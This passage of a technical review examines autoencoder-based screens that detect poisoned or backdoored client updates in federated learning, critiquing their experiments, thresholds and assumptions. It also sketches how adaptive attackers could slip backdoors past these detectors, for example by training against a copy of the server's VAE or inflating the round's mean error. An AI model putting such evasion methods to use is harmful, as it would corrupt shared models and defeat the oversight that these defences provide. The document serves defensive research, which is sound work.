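$$\alpha^k = \frac{n_k\,(A^k)^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j\,(A^j)^{-L}}$$

A larger $L$ reduces the weight of clients with high errors more, and the experiments used $L=2$. Suppose 20 clients have equal amounts of data, and 14 are honest with an error of 0.5 while six are attackers with an error of 5. The honest clients have an anomaly score of 1 and the attackers a score of 6/1.5 = 4, so each attacker counts one sixteenth as much as an honest client. The attackers' combined share of the average falls from 30% to 2.6%.

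However, the 1s in the anomaly score make the formula depend on the scale of the errors. If the honest clients' error is 0.001 and the attackers' is 0.1, a hundred times larger, the attackers' anomaly score is still only 1.1 and they keep 26% of the weight in the average. Anyone who uses credit scores on small weights should rescale the errors first.

The paper also describes experiments with a hard cutoff, which sets a client's share to zero if its anomaly score is above the round's average and leaves it at $n_k/n$ otherwise. As written, this rule makes the shares add up to less than one after an exclusion, which would shrink the whole model. An implementation therefore has to replace $n$ with the number of examples held by the remaining clients.

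In the experiments, the server drew 20 writers per round, 30% of them abnormal. The abnormal writers flipped the signs of their weights, added noise, or trained to increase the loss. Both versions of the screen gave a more accurate model than Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median under all three attacks. The hard cutoff came close to the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers, and the screen beat the geometric median by 10% or more under sign-flipping. Li and colleagues measured only the shared model's accuracy, so we don't know how many attackers the screen caught or how many honest writers it dropped.

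They also argue that training with credit scores must converge whenever federated averaging does, because the scores add up to one. That reason seems insufficient, since weights that add up to one still produce a different model if they consistently favour clients whose updates are easy to reconstruct. Writers with unusual handwriting are the most likely to lose out.

### The VAE version of 2020

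The 2019 detector needed a stock of honest updates from clients, which a server under attack may not have. The 2020 version trains on public data instead (later work looks for ways to do without it). The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The server takes a public dataset for the same task and trains the task model on it centrally, in the ordinary way. It saves the model's weights at each step.
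2. It draws a surrogate vector from each saved set of weights, again by random sampling.
3. It trains a VAE on these vectors. The VAE has two hidden layers of 500 units and a latent dimension of 100.
4. In every federated round, it draws the surrogate vector of each client's update, passes it through the VAE and records the reconstruction error.
5. It computes the mean of the round's errors and drops every update above it.
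6. It averages the remaining updates, weighted by the size of each client's dataset as in federated averaging.

Central training uses data from all the classes at once, so its weights aren't skewed towards any one client's data, and Li and colleagues call them unbiased. Each client's update is skewed towards its own data. The method assumes that this skew shifts an honest update away from the central weights far less than an attack shifts a malicious one. In support, the paper plots the VAE's latent codes in two dimensions for noise on MNIST and sign-flipping on FEMNIST. In both plots, the honest updates lie near the central ones and the malicious updates lie far away. Neither plot covers a backdoor, for which the assumption is much riskier.

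Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, the cutoff does not require an estimate of the number of attackers. If every honest client has an error of 1 and every attacker an error of 10, the mean is 3.7 with 30% attackers, 5.5 with 50% and 9.1 with 90%, and it separates the groups perfectly in each case. However, some client lies above the mean in nearly every round, even when there are no attackers.

Training on saved weights has two consequences. First, for a neural network, the central run probably has to start from the same initial weights as the federated one. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so two runs from different starting points can reach equally good models with very different weights, and a detector trained on one would score the other as abnormal. The 2019 version avoided this by using the clients' own earlier weights. Second,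 the VAE learns every stage of training as normal, so a client that sends back an early, barely trained model in round 300 might get a low error, although averaging it in would undo some of the progress. A conditional VAE that receives the round number could catch this, but the 2020 screen was not conditional.

### The theorem for linear regression

The case that Li and colleagues make for detection rests on a theorem about linear regression, where the model predicts $\langle w,x\rangle$ for an input $x$ and training minimises the squared error. Suppose that attackers hold a fraction $f_a$ of the total weight in the average and each adds a disturbance ψ to its update. The average then comes out as $w+f_a\psi$ instead of $w$. Client $k$ takes the next step of gradient descent from there, with learning rate η and a batch of $B$ examples $x_{k,j}$. Because the gradient is linear in the weights,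 the disturbance passes through this step separately from everything else:

$$\Delta_k = f_a\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] - f_a\,\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{B} x_{k,j}\,\langle x_{k,j},\psi\rangle\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the expected difference between the client's new weights with and without the attack. On the right, the first term is the disturbance and the second is the part that honest training removes. Suppose a model has a single weight, the attackers make up 30% of the average and add 5 to what they submit, and an honest step corrects a tenth of any deviation. The weight then ends up off by 0.3 × 5 × 0.9 = 1.35.

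Both parts of their argument follow from the formula. If $f_a=0$, there is no damage for any ψ. A small ψ does little damage, so an attacker must choose between a weak attack and a detectable one.

Although real models are not linear, the formula should hold approximately in the case the trade-off is about, because for a small disturbance and a single step, a neural network's gradient is also roughly linear in the weights. Nonlinearity may therefore matter less to the trade-off than three problems that arise even in linear regression.

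The theorem concerns expected values. Zero-mean Gaussian noise has $\mathbb{E}[\psi]=0$, and if the noise is independent of the data, the second term is also zero. The formula then gives an expected deviation of zero however strong the noise is. Noise does harm through its variance, which the theorem leaves out, although the paper's experiments include additive noise as an attack.

The theorem also covers one round. If the attackers in the example add 5 every time, the deviation grows from 1.35 to 2.57 after the second round and levels off at 13.5, ten times the damage of the first. A disturbance that looks harmless in one round can therefore do serious harm over many. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, turned this into a general limit. They consider any training procedure that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds, and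 show that attackers can hide small, consistent pushes within the natural spread of honest gradients. Even on well-behaved problems with a single minimum, the procedure can be left with an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

no matter how long it runs. Here δ is the attackers' share, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. The VAE screen judges every round afresh, so it has the weakness they describe, though their proof doesn't allow for anything the server may have learned from public data. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend averaging each client's updates over time, which cancels the honest noise and leaves the persistent push visible.

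Finally, the size of a deviation in the weights is a poor measure of harm. In a linear text classifier, for example, one input feature might record whether a particular odd sentence occurs. Honest clients never see the sentence, so the feature is always zero in their data. If an attacker changes only that feature's weight, the change $\psi$ satisfies $\langle\psi,x\rangle = 0$ for every honest example $x$. The change therefore affects no ordinary predictions, and honest training never corrects it, so small changes add up over successive rounds. The trade-off between weak and visible attacks does not apply to such a backdoor.

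### The experiments

Li and colleagues selected 100 clients in each round. They trained logistic regression on MNIST, a convolutional network on FEMNIST and a recurrent network on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets to be classified as positive or negative. In the two untargeted attacks, 30 or 50 of the 100 clients were malicious. In the backdoor attacks, 20 were malicious on MNIST and 30 on the other two datasets. The backdoor attackers used model replacement to make the image models read a 7 as a 5 and the text model classify any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive.

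| Attack | Dataset | Attackers per 100 clients | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | all three | 30 or 50 | 1.00 |
| Sign-flipping | all three | 30 or 50 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Backdoor | MNIST | 20 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor | Sentiment140 | 30 | 0.93 |
| Backdoor | FEMNIST | 30 | 0.87 |

In the reported experiments, the screen removed almost all of the attacks' effect, even with 50 attackers, where the geometric median's guarantee no longer holds.

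The untargeted results are close to perfect, but the F1 of 0.87 on FEMNIST does not show which kind of error the screen made. If it caught all 30 attackers, it must also have excluded about nine of the 70 honest clients, which wastes some data. If it excluded no honest clients, it must have missed about seven attackers, letting their enlarged backdoor updates into the average every round.

Attackers who cooperate can each be less conspicuous than one acting alone. Among 100 equal clients, a single attacker must enlarge its update 100 times to replace the model, but 30 cooperating attackers need only about 3.3 times each. A test with 30 attackers is therefore easier for the attackers than a test with one, which may partly explain the lower backdoor scores.

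### How hard the tests were

The public dataset in these experiments was close to ideal. According to *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the server generated its training weights from the test dataset. Benchmark test data comes from the same source as the clients' data, with the same classes and the same style of image or tweet. A hospital network or a keyboard maker would have to use less similar data, and the experiments don't show how quickly the detector gets worse as the similarity decreases. The accuracy figures may also be inflated if the same test examples were used to measure the final model, because the server would have favoured updates that resemble a model trained on those examples. The effect is probably slight, since the shared model never learned from them directly.

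The attacks were mostly crude. Li and colleagues don't give the strength of their noise, but Gu, He and colleagues (2021), who reran the screen as a baseline in *FREPD*, used noise with a standard deviation of 20 and sign-flipping with a factor of 4. Ben Ghali and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to wreck an undefended model. On a surrogate vector of 3,000 weights, the stronger noise adds about 1.2 million to the squared length and the weaker adds 30. A simple limit on the update's length would catch the stronger noise without a VAE. Sign-flipping at its original strength is a somewhat better test because it doesn't change the length.

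Tests of this kind were common. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 defences and found that about 40% relied on tests with simple attacks, such as random noise and flipped signs or labels, and about 30% were tested only on MNIST. Their results for the trimmed mean show why the choice of dataset matters. With 20% attackers and a stronger attack, a model trained on MNIST by federated averaging lost less than 1% accuracy, while the loss on CIFAR-10 reached 50%. The perfect backdoor score on MNIST, with a logistic regression of only 7,850 weights, is therefore the least informative of the three.

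The 2020 paper still did better than most by that survey's standards. It used text as well as images, tested on data that divides naturally into clients, and simulated many clients with only some taking part in each round, a setting that only 24% of the surveyed papers used. Like nearly all of them, it reported accuracy for the shared model as a whole, which can hide what happens to an honest writer whom the screen keeps excluding.

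Li and colleagues' boldest claim is that even attackers who know about the screen cannot learn its threshold in advance, because it depends on all the updates in a round, and so the known strategies for evading detection do not apply. They ran no experiment on this. An attacker doesn't need to know the threshold to know that a lower reconstruction error is safer, and can usually pass by looking a little more normal than the average client. The server's training data is assumed to be public, so the attacker can train a similar VAE and add its reconstruction error to the objective when training the backdoor. An attacker with several clients could also send one extreme update to raise the mean error, and with it the threshold, for the others. Keeping the sampled positions secret would make the imitation less exact, but a VAE trained on a different sample of the same weights would probably still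 be a useful guide.

Other groups got weaker results with the screen. Gu and colleagues gave each MNIST client only two digits and drew 50 clients per round. Against a single backdoor attacker the screen did well, tying for second with the geometric median, behind their own method. When 30% of the drawn clients were attackers, some malicious updates passed as honest and the model learned the backdoor, although Li and colleagues had reported a perfect F1 on the same dataset with 20% attackers. Zhang and colleagues compared the screen with their own detector, which examines how each client's model responds to sample inputs. Their detector's F1 was on average 35.4% higher with IID data and 40.2% higher with non-IID data. On non-IID data the VAE screen missed 12% of attackers on CIFAR-10 and 15% on Yahoo Answers, a text dataset. These misses are too few to explain the gap in F1, so most of it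 probably came from honest clients that the screen excluded. Both groups were promoting a competing method and had little reason to tune the screen carefully, but their findings agree with the original table, where the backdoor scores were already the weakest.

The disagreement is hard to settle by rerunning the original experiments. The paper's code repository, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust FL* (Suyi32), contains only the MNIST part, with commands for each attack and each competing defence. The VAE is provided as an already trained download, and the repository's list of source files includes no script for training it.

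## Training the detector without a large clean dataset, and choosing its input

Li and colleagues' 2020 VAE screen needs public data that resembles the clients' data. A server without such data could use a detector that needs no training, or train one on the clients' updates after trying to remove the malicious ones. It could also ask the clients for networks that generate test data, or run each client's model on a few of the server's own inputs and compare the models' internal responses.

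### An untrained network as the detector

In *Detecting Malicious Model Updates from Federated Learning on Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, Gu and Yang (2021) proposed FedCVAE, a screen that needs neither public data nor training. In each round, the server takes a surrogate vector $s_k$ from each client's update and computes the geometric median $g$ of these vectors. It then passes the difference $d_k=s_k-g$ through a CVAE together with the round number, and uses the reconstruction error as the client's score.

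It isn't obvious why this should work, because a VAE normally detects anomalies only after it has learned what normal inputs look like. Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues (2024), in *FedCAM*, observe that without prior training, vectors near zero have errors near zero and long vectors have large ones. Expanding the error for an input $d$ and an output $f(d)$ shows why:

$$\lVert d-f(d)\rVert^2 = \lVert d\rVert^2 - 2\,d\cdot f(d) + \lVert f(d)\rVert^2$$

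An untrained network has small random weights, so its output is usually much shorter than its input and points in an unrelated direction. If the output is a tenth as long as the input, the last term is 1% of $\lVert d\rVert^2$. If the surrogate vector has 1,000 coordinates, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the middle term is roughly 0.6%. The error is then within about 2% of $\lVert d\rVert^2$.

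The score is little more than the squared distance from the geometric median, which the server could compute without a network. The round number can't help either, because an untrained network hasn't learned how normal updates change from round to round. If the differences $d_k$ are very small, the network may even make the scores worse, because its fixed offsets and the random draw of the latent code affect the output regardless of the input and can be larger than the differences.

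Distance from the geometric median is still a useful score. It works from the first round, tolerates any share of attackers well below one half, and exposes strong noise and enlarged updates. However, it does not measure direction, and the lone backdoor attacker in the earlier CIFAR-10 measurements would probably have gone undetected.

### Training on the clients' own updates

A server can also train a VAE on the updates it receives, but some of them may be malicious. Huang (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, points out that a VAE trained on such a mixture learns to reproduce both kinds of update, which narrows the gap between their errors. Huang's method, Dual-VAE with Truncated Gaussian (DVTG), tries to clean the training set first:

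1. The server collects updates in early rounds and trains an ordinary VAE on all of them.
2. It keeps the half with the lowest reconstruction errors and trains a second VAE on these, with a different prior.
3. In later rounds, it excludes clients whose error under the second VAE is unusually high compared with the errors in the selected half.

The second VAE's prior is a standard Gaussian truncated at −2.5 and 2.5 in each latent dimension. Because 98.8% of a standard Gaussian lies between these limits, truncation changes the KL term by only about 0.01 per dimension, provided the encoder's codes also stay within them. If they don't, the KL term is infinite, because the truncated prior has zero probability outside the limits.

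Limiting the codes can greatly increase the reconstruction error of extreme updates, though. In the earlier example with two weights, a linear VAE reconstructed the attacker's enlarged update at (9, 0) as (7.2, 0), with an error of 3.24. With its code limited to 2.5, the reconstruction stops at about (3.5, 0) and the error rises to about 30. The honest updates keep their low errors because their codes are well inside the limits. Limiting the codes could therefore help against the scaling attack, which Huang did not test.

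The experiments used MNIST with 100 clients, most of them holding only two digits, and compared DVTG with a single VAE trained on all the updates:

| Attack | Attackers | Recall, single VAE | Recall, DVTG | Precision, single VAE | Precision, DVTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | 10% | 80.4% | 89.9% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Sign-flipping | 30% | 78.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Additive noise, σ = 0.1 | 10% | 82.6% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 99.1% |
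| Additive noise, σ = 0.1 | 30% | 80.0% | 96.6% | 85.6% | 99.6% |

With 30% of clients flipping signs, the undefended model's accuracy fell to around 50%, while DVTG kept it near 90%. But if all 100 clients take part, a recall of 90.6% still means that about three of the 30 attackers get through each round. The sign-flipping test may also have been fairly easy. Huang's formula reverses the *change* in the weights, but in the experiment as described, the attackers multiply all parameters by −1, which is much more conspicuous.

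Huang did not test two VAEs with an ordinary prior, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the truncation and how much from training twice.

Huang keeps half of the updates, on the assumption that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. But an honest majority doesn't guarantee a clean selection, because the first VAE favours updates that are easy to reproduce. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are attackers who all send the same vector, while the 70 honest updates vary because of uneven data. The attackers' vector appears 30 times in the first VAE's training set, so the VAE can learn it almost perfectly. All 30 malicious updates may then be in the selected half. If so, the second stage would make the detector worse, because they would make up 60% of the second VAE's training data.

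The attacks in the thesis don't create this problem. Random noise has no pattern to learn, so noisy updates keep high errors, and sign-flipped updates from different clients vary as much as honest ones. For future work, Huang suggests looking for coordinated deviations with a network that compares clients with each other.

FREPD, from Gu and colleagues, avoids the selection by assuming that the early rounds are clean.

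Another variant, published in the Chinese journal *Application Research of Computers* (2024), uses a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the training objective by a constant β. The server stabilises the training data by suppressing random attributes of the samples, and trains the detector during federated learning. In tests with non-IID data, this defence produced more accurate models than other defences on MNIST, FEMNIST and next-character prediction in Shakespeare's plays. A large β has the same effect as a large decoder variance and can cause posterior collapse.

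### Test data from the clients

If the server can't collect clean data, perhaps the clients can help it to generate some. *FedGuard* by Chelli, Prigent and colleagues (2023) does this with a CVAE. (It is unrelated to the 2025 *FedGuard*, the method for malicious majorities.)

In each round, the server sends the clients the shared model and a CVAE. Each client trains both on its own data, then returns the updated model and the CVAE's decoder. The server feeds random latent codes and class labels to the decoders to generate labelled synthetic images, and tests every client's model on those images. It then averages only the models that perform well, and does not use reconstruction error to select them.

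Chelli and colleagues tested the defence with 100 clients and four attacks: label flipping, sign-flipping, additive noise and same-value updates. It worked with up to 50% malicious clients, where the alternatives failed. It also works from the first round and needs no auxiliary dataset.

This requires more computing and traffic from the clients. A modest decoder for MNIST, with 20 latent variables, ten class labels and one hidden layer of 400 units, has about 327,000 weights. The MNIST classifier that Bellafqira and colleagues used has about 235,000, so sending both would more than double each client's upload. The client also has to download and train the encoder. Chelli and colleagues describe the overhead as tuneable, but Bellafqira and colleagues call the communication overhead significant and doubt that the method scales.

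The privacy risk is harder to reduce. Bellafqira and colleagues warn that the synthetic data could reveal sensitive information, and the danger is greatest when a client holds data about only a few people. A decoder trained on one clinic's scans learns to generate similar images. If it matches the scans too closely, the server can produce near-copies of data that federated learning was meant to keep at the clinic.

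Malicious clients also send decoders, which they could train on mislabelled images to make honest models fail the test. An honest client whose data contains only 3s and 8s may also do badly on synthetic images of all ten digits. A backdoored model should easily pass a test on images without the trigger, and none of the four attacks was a backdoor.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) describes a version that requires nothing extra from the clients. The server generates the test data with a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce data that scores well on a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator uses the current shared model's weights. This removes the individual decoders and most of the traffic, but the quality of the test data depends on the shared model, which has had little training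 in the first rounds and may already be corrupted by an attack.

### Weights or activations

FedCVAE and DVTG screen the numbers that a client sends. FedGuard runs the client's model on inputs and checks only its final outputs. A detector can also use the model's *activations*, the values that its hidden units compute before the final output. All the activations of one layer for one input form an *activation map*.

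The size of a change in the weights can be a poor guide to its effect on the activations. A hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose 100 of its inputs equal 1 and the rest are 0. If an attacker raises the 100 corresponding weights by 0.01 each, the sum rises by 1. If each of those weights instead rises or falls by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.1. Both changes have a squared length of 0.01, so a score based only on distance is the same for both.

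Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, express the general relation with a linear approximation. Let φ(W) be the vector of average activations of a model with weights $W$, and let a client change the weights by $\Delta W$. Then

$$\lVert\varphi(W+\Delta W)-\varphi(W)\rVert^2 \approx \Delta W^\top J^\top J\,\Delta W$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each weight. The ordinary squared distance $\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$ counts every weight equally, while $J^\top J$ counts each change according to its effect on the activations. A change with $J\,\Delta W=0$ has no effect at this level of approximation and is practically invisible to the screen. Whether that matters depends on the inputs behind $J$. If they include no backdoor trigger, a change that only the trigger brings out may leave no trace.

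Randomly sampled weights require the least computation, but a sample can miss a change to a few weights. Using every weight of one layer covers that layer fully but leaves the rest of the network unchecked. A layer's activations reflect changes in all the layers before it, so they are a more complete input for their size. To obtain them, however, the server has to rebuild each client's model, find suitable inputs, and run the model on them.

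### FedCAM and activation maps

FedCAM, the screen of Bellafqira and colleagues, needs 100 labelled images. They call these the *trigger set*, although they are ordinary images with no connection to a backdoor's trigger. (FL-CLEANER, from the same group, uses 250.) The server keeps the images secret and proceeds as follows:

1. Before federated training starts, it trains a model with the shared architecture on the 100 images and saves a copy after every pass through them.
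2. It records the activations of the second-to-last layer in each copy, subtracts their geometric median and trains a CVAE on the differences. The CVAE also receives the class of each image.
3. In each federated round, it runs every client's model on the 100 images and subtracts the geometric median of the clients' activations.
4. It passes the results through the CVAE, averages each client's reconstruction error over the images and drops every client above the round's mean.

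The second-to-last layer has 128 units, so the 100 images give 12,800 numbers per client. The CVAE is small, with layers of 100 units on either side of eight latent variables. Screening 50 clients takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, which is little computation for a network of this size.

Bellafqira and colleagues compared FedCAM with FedCVAE on MNIST, with 1,000 clients, 50 drawn per round, and 10% or 30% attackers. The two screens did equally well against sign-flipping and against noise with a standard deviation of 1. FedCAM did better when the attackers set every parameter of their models to 0. A vector of zeros is close to the geometric median when the median's weights are small. The model's activations are easy to recognise, though, because a network of zeros doesn't respond to any image.

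FedCAM and FedCVAE differed most on a backdoor that made the model classify an 8 as a 3 whenever the image contained a white square. FedCAM suppressed the attack from the start and kept the model's accuracy at around 90%, the same as without an attack. FedCVAE was unstable and blocked less of the attack as the number of attackers grew.

None of the 100 images contains the white square, so FedCAM must have detected a side effect of the backdoor training. Learning to classify 8s with the square as 3s probably also shifts the activations for ordinary 8s, and the CVAE uses the class label to model the activations typical of an 8. Such side effects were easy to detect in this experiment because the square was large (10 × 10 pixels, about 13% of the image) and the data was IID, so honest models hardly differed from each other. A smaller trigger would have a weaker side effect, and differences between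 honest clients could hide it. The same group later reported that FedCAM did have trouble with non-IID data.

The CVAE is trained on differences between successive stages of one model, but in the federated rounds it scores differences between clients at the same stage. Bellafqira and colleagues attribute the detection of untargeted attacks mainly to subtracting the geometric median, and the detection of backdoors mainly to the CVAE. The distance from the median may therefore account for most of the detection of untargeted attacks here too, as it does in FedCVAE.

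FedCAM's choice of layer leaves a gap, because activations in the second-to-last layer don't depend on the last layer's weights. An attacker could train honestly, swap the last layer's weights for classes 5 and 7, and scale that change up by a factor of 50 to outweigh the other clients, all without changing FedCAM's input. The attacker wouldn't need to know the secret images. Adding the model's outputs to the input would close this gap with almost no overhead.

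### FedNIA and noise as input

FedNIA uses activations from every layer and replaces the images with random noise. In each round, the server generates 100 inputs of Gaussian noise, runs the current shared model and every client's model on them, and averages each unit's activations over the 100 inputs. It then trains a plain, non-variational autoencoder on the shared model's activations and scores each client by the autoencoder's reconstruction error on that client's activations. The autoencoder has a separate branch for each layer, and its training loss averages the branches' errors so that a layer with hundreds of units doesn't outweigh an output layer with ten.

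For some backdoors, pure noise is a better input than real images, even though it resembles neither the clients' data nor a trigger. The corner pixels of an MNIST digit are black, with a value of 0, so ordinary digits can't reveal a change to the weights attached to them. Noise can, because it gives every pixel a nonzero value. For example, suppose a first-layer ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative sums, has zero offset and an incoming weight vector of length 1. Its average activation on standard Gaussian noise is about 0.40. If a backdoor raises the weights of nine corner pixels from 0 to 0.5, the length grows to 1.80 and the average activation to 0.72, while the response to ordinary digits stays the same.

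Hallaji and colleagues placed the trigger for handwritten characters in the lower right corner, where the pixels are normally always black, which should suit their method. Colour photographs have no such pixels, so the CIFAR-10 experiments are a stronger test of this point.

The FedNIA experiments used 50 clients, of which one to ten (at most 20%) were malicious, and non-IID data from three image datasets. The attackers corrupted images, flipped labels or planted backdoors. FedNIA had the best average rank for every type of attack, but its lead was not statistically significant over RFA, an aggregation rule based on the geometric median, against backdoors, or over the clustering defence FLAME against label flipping. All the attackers poisoned their training data and then sent whatever update resulted, so the results don't cover model replacement.

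In tests on handwritten characters without attackers, FedNIA at first learned more slowly than plain averaging but later caught up. Hallaji and colleagues attribute the delay to the time the autoencoder needs to learn. The server does all the extra computing, which grows in proportion to the number of clients.

The autoencoder's contribution is less clear. In the published algorithm, the shared model supplies one averaged vector of activations per round. An autoencoder trained on a single vector can learn to output that vector for any input, and its error is then just the distance between a client's activations and those of the shared model. The paper gives a batch size of ten, so the actual program may have used more vectors. A comparison with the plain distance would have shown how much the autoencoder adds.

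The reference is also only as clean as the shared model. A client can't influence it within the current round, but an attack that gets through becomes part of the next round's reference. Hallaji and colleagues expect the honest majority to keep this effect small. That seems reasonable if attacks get through only occasionally, but less so if they persistently push the model in one direction. They also tested adaptive attackers who did not know which defence the server used, and leave stronger adaptive attacks and extreme data imbalance to future work.

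A related method, LayerCAM-AE, gives the autoencoder heat maps that show which parts of an image influence a model's answer. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2024) introduced it and tested it on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Zheng's later version, *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks*, reports a recall of 1.0 and a false positive rate of 0. Its abstract compares the method with "defense models" called ResNet-50 and REGNETY-800MF, but these are standard image classifiers, so it is hard to judge what the perfect scores mean.

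LayerCAM-AE flags an update only if its client's heat maps look suspicious over several rounds. This protects honest clients from a single bad reading, but it also gives attackers time to act, and model replacement needs only one round. If the server draws 50 of 1,000 clients per round, each client takes part about once every 20 rounds, so three suspicious appearances would take around 60 rounds.

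### What each method needs

The table includes the 2020 VAE screen for comparison.

| Method | Data the server needs | Input to the score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE screen of 2020 | A large public dataset for the same task | Sampled weights | Central training produces weights like those of honest clients |
| FedCVAE | None | Sampled weights minus their geometric median | Malicious updates lie further from the median than honest ones |
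| DVTG | None | Updates | The updates that are easiest to reconstruct are honest |
| β-VAE variant | Training samples with their random attributes suppressed | Updates | The suppression keeps the features typical of normal updates |
| FedGuard (2023) | None, but every client sends a decoder | Performance on synthetic data | Enough decoders produce realistic, correctly labelled data |
| FedCAM | 100 labelled images | Activations of one layer | An attack changes the activations for ordinary images |
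| FedNIA | None | Activations of all layers on noise | The shared model is mostly clean, and an attack changes its response to noise |

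## Setting the cutoff between benign and malicious

A detector such as FedCAM gives the server one error per client, and the server then needs a cutoff above which an error counts as too high. A fixed cutoff is risky when data is uneven across clients, because the size of honest clients' errors can't be predicted. Most detectors therefore calculate the cutoff from the current round's errors.

### Dropping everyone above the mean

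The 2020 VAE screen excludes every client whose error is above the round's mean, and Bellafqira and colleagues kept this rule for FedCAM. Suppose ten honest clients have errors of 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.9. The mean is 1.45, so the server drops five of them although nobody is attacking. It would drop the same five if all the errors were a thousand times smaller. When errors are spread symmetrically, half of them lie above the mean. If a few honest clients have much larger errors than the rest, the share is somewhat lower (37% for an exponential distribution).

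Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025) tested FedCAM without any attackers in *FedCLEAN*, the first version of their FL-CLEANER paper. They used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and split each dataset among the clients in two uneven ways. FedCAM excluded between 47% and 49% of the honest clients in all four tests.

Accuracy changed surprisingly little, with FedCAM's final model within about one percentage point of the undefended one in each test. Li and colleagues also report a negligible loss of accuracy for their VAE screen when every client is honest. If different clients are excluded each round, the server averages half as many updates, which makes each round noisier but excludes no client permanently.

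If the same clients have reconstruction errors above the mean in every round, the model never learns from their data. Overall accuracy on MNIST would barely drop, because other clients hold the same digits.

The mean rule works much better during a crude attack. When attackers added noise, sent a constant or scaled up their updates, FedCAM caught every attacker and excluded no honest clients. The attackers' errors were so large that the mean lay well above every honest client's error. The number of honest clients excluded is therefore highest when there is no attack, which is probably most of the time in a deployed system.

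### Fitting a distribution to clean rounds

Gu and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, accepting a malicious update whose reconstruction error is below the mean. Their defence, FREPD, treats the first five rounds as clean, on the assumption that attackers need time to compromise devices. The server trains a VAE on the updates from these rounds, then fits a probability distribution to their reconstruction errors.

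The candidates are eight standard families, among them the normal, log-normal, gamma and beta distributions. To choose one, the server uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of observed errors below each value $x$, written $F_n(x)$, with the share $F(x)$ that the fitted distribution predicts. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two:

$$D = \max_x \lvert F_n(x) - F(x)\rvert$$

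If 60% of the observed errors are below 1.2 and a candidate predicts 50%, its $D$ is at least 0.10. A smaller $D$ means a better fit.

From the sixth round on, the server first drops every client whose error is above the mean. It then uses the fitted distribution to calculate how probable each remaining client's error would be for an honest client, and keeps the clients with the most probable errors. This second step can't bring back an honest client that the mean rule has dropped, so in the example with ten honest clients, FREPD would keep five at most.

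The second step is also hard to reproduce. In the paper, the server accepts an update if its probability is higher than that of 90% of the updates. Read literally, this rule keeps about five of 50 clients, though perhaps Gu and colleagues meant to drop the lowest tenth. On either reading, the server excludes a fixed share of clients even if all the errors fit the distribution perfectly, which gives up the main advantage of using a distribution.

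Five rounds may not be enough to learn what normal errors look like. In the MNIST experiment, the server drew 50 of 1,000 clients per round, so at least three quarters of the clients had not taken part when the clean period ended. The server also fitted the distribution to errors on updates the VAE had trained on, and a network usually reconstructs its training data better than new data. Errors on honest updates in later rounds could therefore look suspiciously high. Updates also tend to change as the model converges, while the fitted distribution stays fixed.

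Gu and colleagues tested FREPD with 10% or 30% attackers on three datasets: sensor readings from passing vehicles, MNIST with two digits per client, and ten lower-case letters from FEMNIST with five classes per client. FREPD gave the most accurate model on the vehicle data and MNIST against noise, sign-flipping and same-value updates (every coordinate set to 100). On FEMNIST, it was the most accurate only under sign-flipping, and the geometric median alone did better under noise and same-value attacks.

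In these experiments, FREPD screened the updates and then took the geometric median of those that remained. It differed from using the geometric median alone only in the screening, so the screening made the model worse on FEMNIST, probably because it excluded honest clients whose letters the model needed.

FREPD combines the remaining updates with a geometric median, whereas the 2020 VAE screen used a plain average, so some of FREPD's lead may have come from the geometric median rather than the better cutoff. The best evidence for FREPD is the MNIST backdoor test in which 30% of clients were attackers. The backdoor got through both the VAE screen and the geometric median alone, while FREPD had the lowest backdoor accuracy and the highest accuracy on ordinary digits. Gu and colleagues measured only the final model's accuracy, so the share of honest clients that FREPD dropped is unknown.

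### Accepting clients until there is a gap

Ben Ghali and colleagues start from the observation that honest errors should be close together and attackers' errors much higher, with a gap in between. FedCLEAN, which extends FedCAM, looks for this gap. The server sorts the clients by error and accepts the one with the lowest. It then accepts the next client if its error is less than δ above the previous one, and continues until it reaches a gap of δ or more. It drops everyone beyond the gap. The size of δ depends on the round:

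$$\delta = \lambda\,\big(\max_u \epsilon_u - \min_u \epsilon_u\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_u$ is the error of client $u$, and the experiments used λ = 0.3. For the ten honest clients with errors from 1.0 to 1.9, δ is 0.3 × (1.9 − 1.0) = 0.27. The gaps between consecutive errors are all 0.1, which is less than δ, so the server accepts every client.

The gap rule needs a detector that gives low errors even to honest clients with unusual data, and FedCAM's CVAE did not do this reliably. FedCLEAN therefore changes the CVAE's training. The server trains its copy of the initial model on 250 labelled images instead of 100. It discards the activations from the first ten epochs (passes through the images), which are noisy and unlike later ones, and saves those from the next ten. After subtracting the geometric median as before, it applies a sigmoid function to squeeze every value into the range 0 to 1.

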